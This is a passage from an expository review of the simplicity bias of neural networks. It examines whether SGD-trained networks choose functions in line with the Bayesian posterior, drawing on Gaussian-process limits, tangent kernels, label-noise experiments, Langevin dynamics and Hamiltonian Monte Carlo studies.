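Here k is a frequency and |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave at that frequency. The second measure uses polynomials instead of waves, and their order instead of frequency. The third rounds the outputs to ten levels and applies Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures were correlated across random networks, so the survey does not show which kind of simplicity matters most.

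Several of the components varied in these experiments are standard in modern networks. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the signals within a layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the layer. Multiplicative interactions multiply internal signals together.

| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
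| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU units (close relatives of ReLU) | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization | Stops depending on weight size |
| Residual connections | Stays near the lowest levels at any depth |
| Multiplicative interactions | Rises, even with ReLU units |
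| Number of units per layer, size of bias terms | Does not change |

The effect of depth therefore depends on the activation function. Extra tanh layers with large weights make functions more complex, while extra ReLU layers leave them simple, consistent with the earlier proof that such layers never raise the average entropy of very wide networks. Almost every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with finely adjusted weights. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer, the functions became simple again. Tanh and sine networks kept some of their complexity after shuffling, because it depended partly on the sizes of the weights, which shuffling does not change.

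The survey's most extreme case is an architecture the researchers called the unbiased learner. It adds up waves of fixed frequencies, and its parameters set each wave's strength and starting point. No frequency has an advantage, so random parameters produce something like white noise. When trained on 40% of the photograph's pixels, it matched those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random. The researchers also report that guess and check does not find solutions that generalize with this architecture.

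The results extend in part to transformers. Teney and colleagues replaced the trained weights of GPT-2, a transformer language model, with random ones. They gave the network one random token (a word or piece of a word), had it generate 100 more by always taking the most probable next token, and repeated this 1,000 times with fresh weights. The sequences were fairly compressible on average. Replacing the GELU units with ReLU made them more compressible, while using tanh or sine units, or a larger scaling factor in the layer normalization, made them less compressible. But compressible text is indirect evidence of a simple function, because each token the network produces becomes part of its next input.

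### When a different bias works better

Teney and colleagues argue from these results that every architecture has a characteristic complexity, which is visible with random weights and carries over to trained networks. This complexity is low for the most popular architectures, and they suggest that researchers settled on those designs because real data often follow simple patterns. On this view, an architecture with higher complexity should do better when the target is complex.

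They tested this with a task built on remainders. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether their sum leaves a small or a large remainder when divided by M. As M falls from 10 to 7 to 4, the label switches back and forth more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalized only for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions (the rules by which units turn their summed input into an output) solved all three versions once the researchers multiplied each unit's input by a suitable constant. This raises complexity much as larger weights do. The best constant grew as the task became harder. But some activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the target's complexity is not enough.

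A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a grey band, and both the digit and the band's shade predicted the label. Networks with low characteristic complexity learned to use the shade, which is the easier rule. Networks with intermediate complexity made the most use of the digit, and those with higher complexity were less accurate on it.

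In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that improve accuracy on held-out data. An outer loop adjusted the activation function's shape while an inner loop trained networks with it. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU and improved accuracy only slightly. When the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activation functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which decision trees often outperform neural networks, the learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

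The largest gain came on 22 arithmetic-like tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. A single activation function learned from all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. Because the search used these same tasks, the result is better evidence that ReLU suits them poorly than that the new function would do well elsewhere. The search also optimized accuracy, not complexity. On one set of street-number photographs, ReLU and learned functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so the search had changed something that the complexity measure doesn't capture.

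The best strength of simplicity bias depends on the task, even within image classification. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of large models trained to match images with text. They measured simplicity bias as a model's sensitivity to the coarse, slowly varying parts of an image, divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoothing one model's ReLU units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 after further training, but hardly changed an older measure. Models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images that differed from their training data, while those with a weaker bias were better at resisting adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error.

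### The optimizer's part

All the training in these studies used gradients, so changing the architecture may also have affected how training went. This problem is most serious for σ_w, which sets both the prior and the starting weights. Peleg and Hein showed with rescaled ReLU classifiers that the starting weights can matter on their own. Teney and colleagues also found that ReLU networks trained on the photograph learned visibly different functions depending on the size of their starting weights, although weight size had made no difference to random ReLU networks. They attributed the differences to difficulties in optimization, which could also explain some of the extra test error at σ_w = 8.

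Mingard and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the prior predicts what training finds. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m independently drawn training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For each complexity K, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied the average by the prior P(K). This predicted a distribution of complexities without using SGD. The prediction captured the main trends in the trained networks at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, for several targets and training set sizes, so training dynamics probably don't account for most of the difference between the two settings. But the test groups functions by complexity, so an optimizer could match the predicted complexities while favouring functions with fewer test errors within each group.

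The unbiased learner rules out one strong form of the optimizer explanation, that gradient training leads to good solutions whatever the architecture. It leaves open how much gradient training adds when the architecture is good. In 2025, Teney and colleagues found that the length of training matters too. They joined digit images to CIFAR-10 images so that either half predicted the label, and used a learned activation function to steer networks towards the harder CIFAR-10 half. After enough further training, the networks depended mainly on the digits again.

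A large effect of architecture also does not imply a small effect of the optimizer. If an optimizer halved test error at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, the contrast between them would remain. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect SGD to contribute by enabling feature learning, in which a network's internal layers adapt to the data. They think this is probably an important reason neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and they attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases that probably come from the optimizer.

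## Trained networks compared with the Bayesian prediction

The tanh experiments grouped functions by complexity, but testing the sampler claim requires comparing P_SGD(f|S) with P_B(f|S) for individual functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2021) makes this comparison and provides most of the direct evidence for the claim.

### What counts as a function

The main experiment classified MNIST digits as even or odd. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units was trained on 10,000 images and tested on 100. Only networks that fit the training data counted, so each function was represented by a string of 100 zeros and ones, one for each test image.

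For P_SGD, the researchers counted these strings across one million training runs. Most of their other experiments used between 10,000 and a million. The loss was the squared difference between the network's output and a target of −1 for even digits and 1 for odd ones.

Sampling random networks until some fit the data can't provide the Bayesian posterior, because a random network essentially never classifies all 10,000 digits correctly. The researchers instead calculated the posterior for an infinitely wide version of the network, for which exact formulas exist.

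### The Gaussian-process limit

When a network with random weights processes an image, its output is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer, each multiplied by its own random weight. In a very wide network, this sum has many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the output follows a bell curve across random draws of the weights. The outputs for several images follow a joint bell curve. If the average output is zero, this joint curve depends only on the covariances, which measure how strongly the outputs for each pair of images vary together. A distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process if the outputs for every finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve.

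Radford Neal showed in 1994 that networks with one hidden layer have this limit. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by calculating the covariance κ layer by layer:

κ₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′) / d

κ_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]

Here d is the number of input values, σ_w and σ_b set the spread of the weights and biases, and φ is the activation function. E is an average over pairs of values z(x) and z(x′) from the joint Gaussian distribution of the layer below. The calculation uses the overlap between two images to predict how similar the network's outputs for them will tend to be, without randomly drawing any weights.

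Conditioning on the training set then takes only matrix arithmetic. Let X be the training images, y their targets and x* the test images. The outputs on the test images follow a joint bell curve with

mean = κ(x*, X) [κ(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ y

covariance = κ(x*, x*) − κ(x*, X) [κ(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ κ(X, x*)

The matrix I is the identity, and σ² controls how far the outputs can be from their targets. Mingard and colleagues set σ² to 0.002 to imitate a network that SGD has trained to a small loss.

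Suppose there is one training image, with target 1, and one test image. Before training, each output has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. With σ² at zero, the test output has a posterior mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The probability that this output is positive, which gives the label 1, is 98%. If the correlation is only 0.5, the probability falls to 72%. For the MNIST experiment, the researchers drew the outputs on all 100 test images together, turned positive values into 1 and the rest into 0, and recorded the resulting string of 100 labels. They repeated this a million times.

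*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) proves that a wide network's posterior, and not just its prior, converges to that of the Gaussian process. But the posterior that Mingard and colleagues sampled is not quite the one they defined. Their definition keeps every function that gives the right training labels, whatever the size of its outputs, while the formula above requires outputs close to −1 or 1. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, requiring only a positive output on the training image would lower the probability of a positive test output from 98% to 86%. The researchers believe that the differences are small in practice.

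### The main result

Functions sampled from the posterior misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and networks trained with SGD misclassified 1.88%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior's probability and 97.70% of SGD's. A shared function's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each distribution.

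There are 2^100 ways to label the test images, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a large enough network could produce any of them while fitting the training set. More than half of these labellings have between 47 and 53 errors. Only 166,751 have three errors or fewer:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

That is about 10^(−23) percent of the total, so a distribution favours this group only if it gives its members a far higher average probability than the other labellings. For example, there are 4,950 labellings with two errors and about 1.7 × 10^13 with ten. The two-error group is more likely only if its labellings are on average at least 3.5 billion times as probable as the ten-error ones.

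The posterior is biased strongly enough to do this. To measure the bias, Mingard and colleagues needed the probabilities of functions far too rare to sample, so they used a different approximation, expectation propagation (EP). The posterior has no exact formula when every training label must be right, so EP substitutes the bell curve that resembles it most closely. They flipped a chosen number of the correct test labels at random and calculated the probability of the result, using 20 random labellings for each number of errors. The average log probability fell almost in a straight line as errors increased, and the probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Functions with few errors also tended to be simple, as measured by the critical sample ratio. To check the estimates, they added up the probabilities of all the labellings, which should total 1. The total was about 0.1,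 which is close for quantities that vary this much.

These results count against the idea that SGD is needed to find the good functions on this task, because a calculation without any training favours the same functions and has a slightly lower error. But the 913 shared functions are not independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that the chance of misclassification varied by orders of magnitude between test images, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Multiplying 100 probabilities, one for each image and most of them close to 1, therefore predicts a function's probability quite accurately. Ten doubtful images are enough to produce 2^10 = 1,024 plausible labellings. The experiment mostly shows that SGD and the posterior misclassify the same few images at similar rates.

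### Other networks and data

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, which they divided into two groups. The second contains IMDb film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the third has 351 radar readings from the ionosphere. The table gives the results for squared-error loss, for which they could sample the posterior directly. The last two columns give the share of each distribution that falls on functions found in both samples.

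| Data and test set | Network and optimizer | Mean error, optimizer | Mean error, posterior | Shared, optimizer | Shared, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 images | Fully connected, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 images | Convolutional, SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| IMDb, 50 reviews | LSTM, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, 50 readings | Fully connected, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

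The mean errors are close in every row, but the rows are not equally informative. On Fashion-MNIST, a single function accounted for over 99% of both samples. SGD and the posterior clearly favor the same function, but the samples contain too little else to compare their probabilities. The IMDb comparison, which used an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time), included only 2,200 trained networks, so many functions will appear in one sample and not the other by chance. The ionosphere result fits the sampler claim less well. Adam found almost nothing that the posterior sample lacked, but more than half of the posterior's probability lay on functions that Adam never found, and Adam had the lower error.

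The researchers also used cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, which penalizes a network for giving the right label a low probability. They estimated the posterior with EP. The posterior probabilities again correlated strongly with those of SGD variants, including Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, although batch size and other training settings shifted the optimizers' probabilities somewhat.

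One comparison with this loss tested an architectural change, adding max-pooling to a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each small patch of a layer's output. Adding it lowered Adam's mean error from 2.25% to 1.96% and made the most common one-error function more probable under both Adam and the posterior. The posterior is calculated without gradient steps, so Adam could not have caused the change in it.

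Agreement was weaker with less data. In a squared-error experiment on MNIST with 1,000 training images, Adagrad found functions that were in the posterior sample only about 40% of the time. With 5,000 or 10,000 images, it did so nearly every time. This fits the dependence on training set size that Pakman and colleagues found.

### A tangent kernel for comparison

Perhaps any two accurate methods would agree this well, because they make few mistakes and the same images are hard for both. A third method, which models very wide networks trained with tiny steps, provides a test.

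Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, explain why such training has an exact solution. As a network gets wider, each weight needs to move less to fit the data, and in the limit the output changes in direct proportion to the changes in the weights. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how much a gradient step on input x′ changes the output for input x. In an infinitely wide network it stays fixed throughout training. With squared-error loss, the average output after training is

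Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

This is the formula for the posterior mean, without the small σ² term and with Θ in place of κ. The two kernels generally differ. The covariance κ describes how outputs vary together before training, while Θ describes how training on one input affects the output on another. Lee and colleagues showed that if gradient descent adjusts only the last layer, then Θ equals κ, and each trained network is a sample from the Bayesian posterior. If it adjusts every layer, the trained outputs still follow a Gaussian process, but it is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. (Linear networks without bias terms are a possible exception.) Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*.

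The sampler claim is not exactly true in a case where theorists can write down both the distribution of trained networks and the Bayesian posterior. Mingard and colleagues say in their review of earlier work that gradient descent samples from the posterior in this case, but Lee and colleagues' result supports this only when gradient descent trains just the last layer.

On the MNIST task, the mean error was 1.61% for the posterior, 1.69% for the tangent kernel and 1.88% for SGD. But the tangent kernel's ten million samples were missing functions that accounted for 34.2% of SGD's probability and 22.5% of the posterior's. Every function that did appear in them also appeared in the other two samples. The tangent kernel gave one function with two errors such a high probability that little was left for the rest.

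The main result is more impressive because similar accuracy does not guarantee a similar distribution over functions, and because real SGD was closer to the posterior than to an idealized model of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the model's infinitesimal learning rate might explain the difference, but they did not establish this.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) found that the Gaussian-process posterior usually outperforms the tangent kernel on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. In the infinite-width limit, then, training all the layers by gradient descent gives no accuracy advantage over the posterior. But this limit excludes feature learning, through which SGD may contribute more.

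### Random labels

The agreement broke down when the researchers replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so about 10% of the labels were wrong. This experiment used 50 test images, and a control run with clean labels used test sets of the same size.

| Training labels | Mean error, SGD | Mean error, posterior |
|---|---|---|
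| All correct | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| 20% random | 13.4% | 5.80% |

With random labels, networks trained with SGD misclassified 6.7 of the 50 images on average, compared with 2.9 for functions sampled from the posterior. The functions found in both samples carried 99.3% of the posterior's probability but 24.3% of SGD's. SGD therefore found almost all the functions that the posterior favours, but most of its runs ended at functions that are very improbable under the posterior.

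Small samples can't explain this. They could reduce the overlap, since two samples from the same widely spread distribution may share few functions, but they would not more than double the mean error.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the failure to weaker bias. Their EP estimates showed that with random labels, a function's posterior probability falls less steeply as its errors increase. On their account, SGD tracks volume only when volumes differ enough to outweigh everything else that affects where training ends up. This is plausible but incomplete, because it explains why the two sets of probabilities would become less correlated but not why SGD should be so much less accurate. They also wrote that at this level of noise, functions with many errors would dominate both distributions, but in the squared-error experiment such functions dominated only SGD's distribution.

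The posterior calculation may explain part of the gap. SGD runs counted only if they matched every training label, including the wrong ones. The Gaussian-process formula penalizes missed targets heavily but still allows them. If fitting a wrong label requires a very improbable function, the posterior can favour functions that miss that label, and these would probably do better on the test images. Ruling this out would require restricting the comparison to posterior samples that fit all 10,000 labels.

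Random networks that fit wrong labels can still have low error. Madhow and Wang proved that the error stays bounded when an adversary corrupts some of the training targets. Their proof starts from a small network that computes the true rule and adds a narrow spike at each corrupted example, which leaves the output on other inputs mostly unchanged. But the bound grows with the network's width, so it doesn't predict a figure like 5.80% for layers of 1,024 units.

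The result counts against the claim that SGD is a Bayesian sampler, but not against the volume hypothesis. If the posterior estimate is right, typical networks that fit the training data generalize well on these noisy data, but SGD fails to find them.

### How far the comparison reaches

The method works only when the same functions recur, which limits it to easy tasks and small test sets. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed, so a million runs would become a trillion. All the tasks had two classes, and for the IMDb reviews the researchers chose the preprocessing so that some functions would be common enough to count. With so few test images, each one also has a large effect on the results. The posterior did better than SGD on the set of 100 clean MNIST images but worse on the set of 50, so differences of half a percentage point are hard to interpret.

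Even on these tasks, the comparison covers only the most probable functions. SGD so rarely ends at a function with 30 errors that nobody can measure how often it does. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that SGD's probabilities continue to track the posterior's beyond the range they sampled. They also judge agreement on a logarithmic scale, because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude, so a function that SGD finds five times as often as the posterior predicts still counts as a good match.

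The cross-entropy results are weaker evidence than the squared-error ones. EP tends to underestimate probabilities, so the researchers multiplied its estimates by a constant that made them add up to 1 over the functions in question. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. They also applied EP only to functions that the optimizer had found, so a strong correlation among those functions cannot show how much of the posterior probability belongs to others. For the ionosphere data, direct sampling with squared-error loss showed that more than half of it belonged to functions the optimizer had not found.

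They tested the approximations on the seven-input network described earlier, where guess and check is feasible. They drew its parameters 10 billion times and kept the draws that fitted 32 training inputs. The resulting probabilities were similar in size to SGD's for every target they tried. EP did well on the simplest targets but badly underestimated the probabilities for more complex ones, while the squared-error formula was reasonably accurate. This is the most direct evidence for the sampler claim, because it uses the posterior exactly as defined. But guess and check only works if fitting functions are common, so they chose targets that random networks produce fairly often. SGD with cross-entropy loss also made the most likely function about twice as probable as the posterior did. They call this difference small relative to the full range of probabilities, but acknowledge that it can matter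 for the average error because that one function dominates.

The Bayesian prediction also assumes infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues object that the argument depends on strong assumptions like this one and does not directly apply to finite, practical networks. The experiments trained finite networks, so the objection concerns only the posterior, and the infinite-width approximation looks reasonable for fully connected networks. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that as these networks get wider, their accuracy after training approaches that of the Gaussian process. The agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process does depend on matching the assumed spread of the parameters. In an earlier and smaller comparison, Valle Pérez and colleagues found a much weaker correlation between the two when they assumed a narrower spread.

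The infinite-width limit is less accurate at predicting the behavior of some convolutional networks used for images. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) reviews evidence that finite trained convolutional networks outperform the infinite limit when the network averages its last layer's outputs over the whole image, but do worse than the limit without this averaging.

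Other researchers have sampled the posterior of finite networks directly. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports that predictions from the posterior were worse than those of networks trained with SGD, both for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and for a text classifier on IMDb. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs more computation, and found that networks trained with SGD make more confident predictions than the posterior does. Combining several such networks trained from different starting points approximated the posterior's predictions reasonably well, but the two were still distinguishable. These studies average the predictions of many sampled networks and define the posterior through the loss, so they don't directly test whether P_SGD(f|S) matches P_B(f|S).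 They suggest that close agreement on classifying digits as even or odd may not carry over to harder tasks.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior likely false for real-world networks. That judgement is about the distribution over parameters, which can differ from the posterior even when the distribution over functions matches it. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue for a weaker correspondence over parameters, in which long training approaches a posterior modified to account for how hard some regions are to reach. Mingard and colleagues make their claim about functions, and they tested it only where the mean error on clean data was below about 7%. They suggest that the optimizer's bias may have more effect on tasks with larger errors.

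## Why gradient training might choose functions by volume

On easy tasks, the probability that SGD finds a given function is roughly the probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to it. The reason is not obvious, because SGD follows the slope of the loss from a single starting point rather than guessing and checking. Mingard and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary learner to match its posterior, and their reasons for expecting neural networks to do so are heuristic.

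### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of a function f is the set of initial parameter settings from which training ends at f, so P_SGD(f|S) measures the size of this basin. The volume of f measures only the settings that already compute f. Mingard and colleagues argue that if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger volumes should also have larger basins.

Suppose a network has a single parameter between 0 and 1. Function A fits the data on an interval of width 0.1, and function B fits it on an interval of width 0.001 further to the right. Guess and check finds A 100 times as often as B. If the ridge in the loss between these intervals is at 0.7, SGD reaches A from 70% of starting points and B from 30%, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. If the ridge is at 0.4, SGD reaches B more often than A.

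The argument is stronger for networks with many parameters, because a region's volume depends on the product of its widths in every direction. A region that is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 2 × 10^41 times the volume. If its basin is only 1% wider in each direction, the basin is still about 21,000 times as large. SGD is then far more likely to find the same function that guess and check favours, although the two ratios differ by 37 orders of magnitude. A loose link between volume and basin size is therefore enough to make SGD favour functions with large volumes, but not to make its probabilities equal the posterior's.

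Nobody has shown that the link between a function's volume and how often training finds it holds in general. A starting point that already fits the data is in the right basin, but a random network almost never fits thousands of examples. Nearly every run therefore starts outside the regions that fit, and where it ends depends on the slopes of the loss surface, which the volumes do not measure.

If the argument is right, SGD should track the posterior less closely when volumes differ less. This fits the failure under label noise, which weakens the posterior's bias. It also fits the weaker agreement with less training data, since the posterior's bias towards low-error functions grew stronger as Mingard and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 digits to 20,000. But noise and training set size also change how hard the task is, so neither result isolates the effect of volume on basins.

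### Arrival of the frequent

Mingard and colleagues find a closer analogy in evolution. An RNA molecule is a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape, and some shapes come from vastly more sequences than others. In 2014, Schaper and Louis described the "arrival of the frequent", in which mutation tends to produce the common shapes first, so evolution often settles on one of them before a rarer alternative appears. To a first approximation, the probability that evolution reaches a shape is proportional to the share of random sequences that fold into it, and the shapes of natural RNA follow this pattern.

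The reasoning is exact for a search that draws its candidates independently. If one acceptable outcome turns up once in a thousand draws and another once in a million, a search that stops at the first acceptable outcome chooses the more common one 99.9% of the time. Guess and check works this way, so it samples from the posterior.

This analogy does not require the search to run until its result no longer depends on where it started. It therefore suits the way Mingard and colleagues trained their networks, since they stopped most runs soon after the training error reached zero. Its weak point is that mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas every SGD step uses the slope of the loss. A rare function could be easy to reach if the slopes from most starting points lead towards it. Mingard and colleagues call the analogy intriguing but say it needs further exploration.

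### SGD as noisy descent

The third explanation comes from statistical physics. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the Langevin equation, which describes a particle that slides downhill while random kicks push it around:

dθ/dt = −∇C(θ) + η(t)

Here C(θ) is the total loss on the training set plus a penalty on large weights, and ∇C is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The kicks η(t) average zero and are equally strong in all directions, with a variance proportional to 2T, where T is called the temperature. If the process runs long enough, the probability of finding the particle at θ settles into the Boltzmann distribution:

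p(θ) ∝ e^(−C(θ)/T)

With a suitable loss and penalty, e^(−C) is the probability of the training labels given θ, multiplied by the prior probability of θ. The Boltzmann distribution at T = 1 is therefore a Bayesian posterior over parameters. A function's probability comes from adding up e^(−C) over all the parameter settings that compute it. If two functions fit the data equally well, the one with the larger volume has the larger total. Smith and Le use the same sum to explain why a single posterior sample often has a lower test error than the lowest point of C. Their explanation is that a sample is more likely to come from a broad valley than a narrow one.

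SGD also receives random kicks, because the gradient on a small batch differs from the gradient on the whole training set. For learning rate r, batch size B and N training examples, Smith and Le derived the strength of this noise:

g = r(N/B − 1) ≈ rN/B

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves g almost unchanged, so if a particular amount of noise is best, the best batch size should rise in proportion to the learning rate. The best batch size did rise this way over two orders of magnitude in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. This supports g as a measure of SGD's noise but does not show that SGD samples from the posterior. To do that, SGD would need noise that is the same everywhere and in every direction, with a strength corresponding to T = 1.

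Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens near the bottom of one valley when the learning rate stays constant. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian and does not change with position, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic. SGD then never settles, but scatters around the minimum in a bell curve. In a single direction with curvature a, where the gradients of individual examples have variance c, the two spreads are

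SGD variance = rc / (2Ba)

posterior variance = 1 / (Na)

The two variances are equal when r = 2B/(Nc). With many directions, a single learning rate r can satisfy this only if the gradient noise variance c is the same in every direction. If one direction is 100 times as steeply curved as another, the posterior variance is 100 times smaller in the steep direction. But if the gradient noise variance is also 100 times larger there, SGD's variance is the same in both. Mandt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SGD can sample exactly from the posterior if it rescales each step by the inverse of the full noise covariance matrix, but that matrix is too big to use for a large network.

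This result also describes only how SGD scatters around one minimum, and leaves out how it got there, which matters most here. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail early in training, when SGD is still searching, and that the time needed to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. They compared the predicted distribution with the posterior for linear and logistic regression, where there is only one minimum.

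### Why equilibrium is out of reach

Researchers can add the right kind of noise artificially, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the posterior that this method samples for a two-layer network. If the penalty on a layer's weights has strength γ and the temperature is T, the prior variance of those weights is T/γ. The penalty and the temperature therefore determine the prior, and the starting weights have no influence in the long run.

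Ordinary SGD often does not reach equilibrium. At equilibrium, the starting weights would no longer affect the result, but Das and colleagues found that their scale alone can greatly change test accuracy when the learning rate is low. The distributions that Mingard and colleagues measured probably did not come from equilibrium either, because their runs stopped so early.

Reducing the noise does not solve the problem. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result may depend on whether training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero. If it does, the network eventually crosses every barrier and reaches the posterior, but if the noise vanishes first, the network stays in whichever valley it entered, however long it trains. Yet noiseless gradient descent generalizes nearly as well as SGD, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason networks find good functions.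 Basins of attraction and the arrival of the frequent are better candidate explanations because they do not depend on equilibrium, but they are much less precise.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* accepts that SGLD samples from the posterior in principle, but only over unrealistically long runs. It also argues that SGD's distribution over parameters differs from the posterior on small scales, however long training lasts.

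### Sampling the posterior of real networks

With enough computation, researchers can sample the posterior of a finite network and compare the samples with networks trained by SGD. Bayesian methods usually average the predictions of many sampled networks, which cancels some individual mistakes. For example, if three binary classifiers each mislabel 20% of images independently, a majority vote mislabels only 10.4%. A posterior average can therefore be more accurate than an SGD network even if SGD samples from the same posterior, so a single trained network should be compared with a single posterior sample. A posterior average that is less accurate than one SGD network is more informative, because the individual samples are probably even less accurate.

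Wenzel, Roth and colleagues obtained such a result in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data), using SGD with momentum plus artificial noise. After the first 150 epochs, they saved a network every 50 epochs. At T = 1, the average of the 27 saved networks classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.22% for a single network trained with SGD.

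Accuracy improved at temperatures below 1/10. Even at T = 10^(−4), the average outperformed both the T = 1 average and the single SGD network. Researchers call these low-temperature distributions cold posteriors. Lowering T to 1/10 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior over weights.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for errors in their sampler, but its statistics matched the theory and changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They also estimated that even infinitely many samples at T = 1 would not close the gap. They suspected the prior. Networks with weights drawn from it put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. This resembles the bias towards constant functions that other researchers count as simplicity bias, but Wenzel and colleagues considered the prior a poor one for the task. Changing the prior's width did not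 help.

They also trained a network with SGD, ran the posterior sampler from there for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The network ended with the same test accuracy as one trained by SGD throughout, so SGD could evidently still find a good function from where the sampler had left the network. The posterior and SGD could therefore still favour similar regions, with the noise at T = 1 merely keeping each sample from settling.

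Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later traced the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, the practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* Augmentation gives the network more evidence than the posterior formula accounts for. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code.

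Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offer another explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. Standard Bayesian networks assume more label noise than carefully labelled datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain, and cooling the posterior partly corrects this. This matters for the sampler claim because P_B(f|S) allows no label noise, and in that respect is closer to a cold posterior than to the T = 1 posterior that performed worse than SGD. It still differs from Wenzel and colleagues' cold posterior, because their cooling also narrowed the prior.

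### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues produced the most accurate samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This method treats the parameters as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion over the landscape in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the samples distributed according to the posterior.

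They ran HMC on 512 specialized processors, using a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. They started three chains from different random points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set, so the total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million epochs of SGD. An ordinary SGD run took 500 epochs. One HMC sample required about 140 times as many passes through the data, which gives some idea of how far SGD may be from equilibrium.

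The table compares results on normal test images and on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. Agreement is the share of normal test images that a method labels the same way as the HMC average. For HMC itself, agreement compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, average of many samples | 89.64% | 70.91% | 94.01% |
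| SGD, one network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 85.48% |
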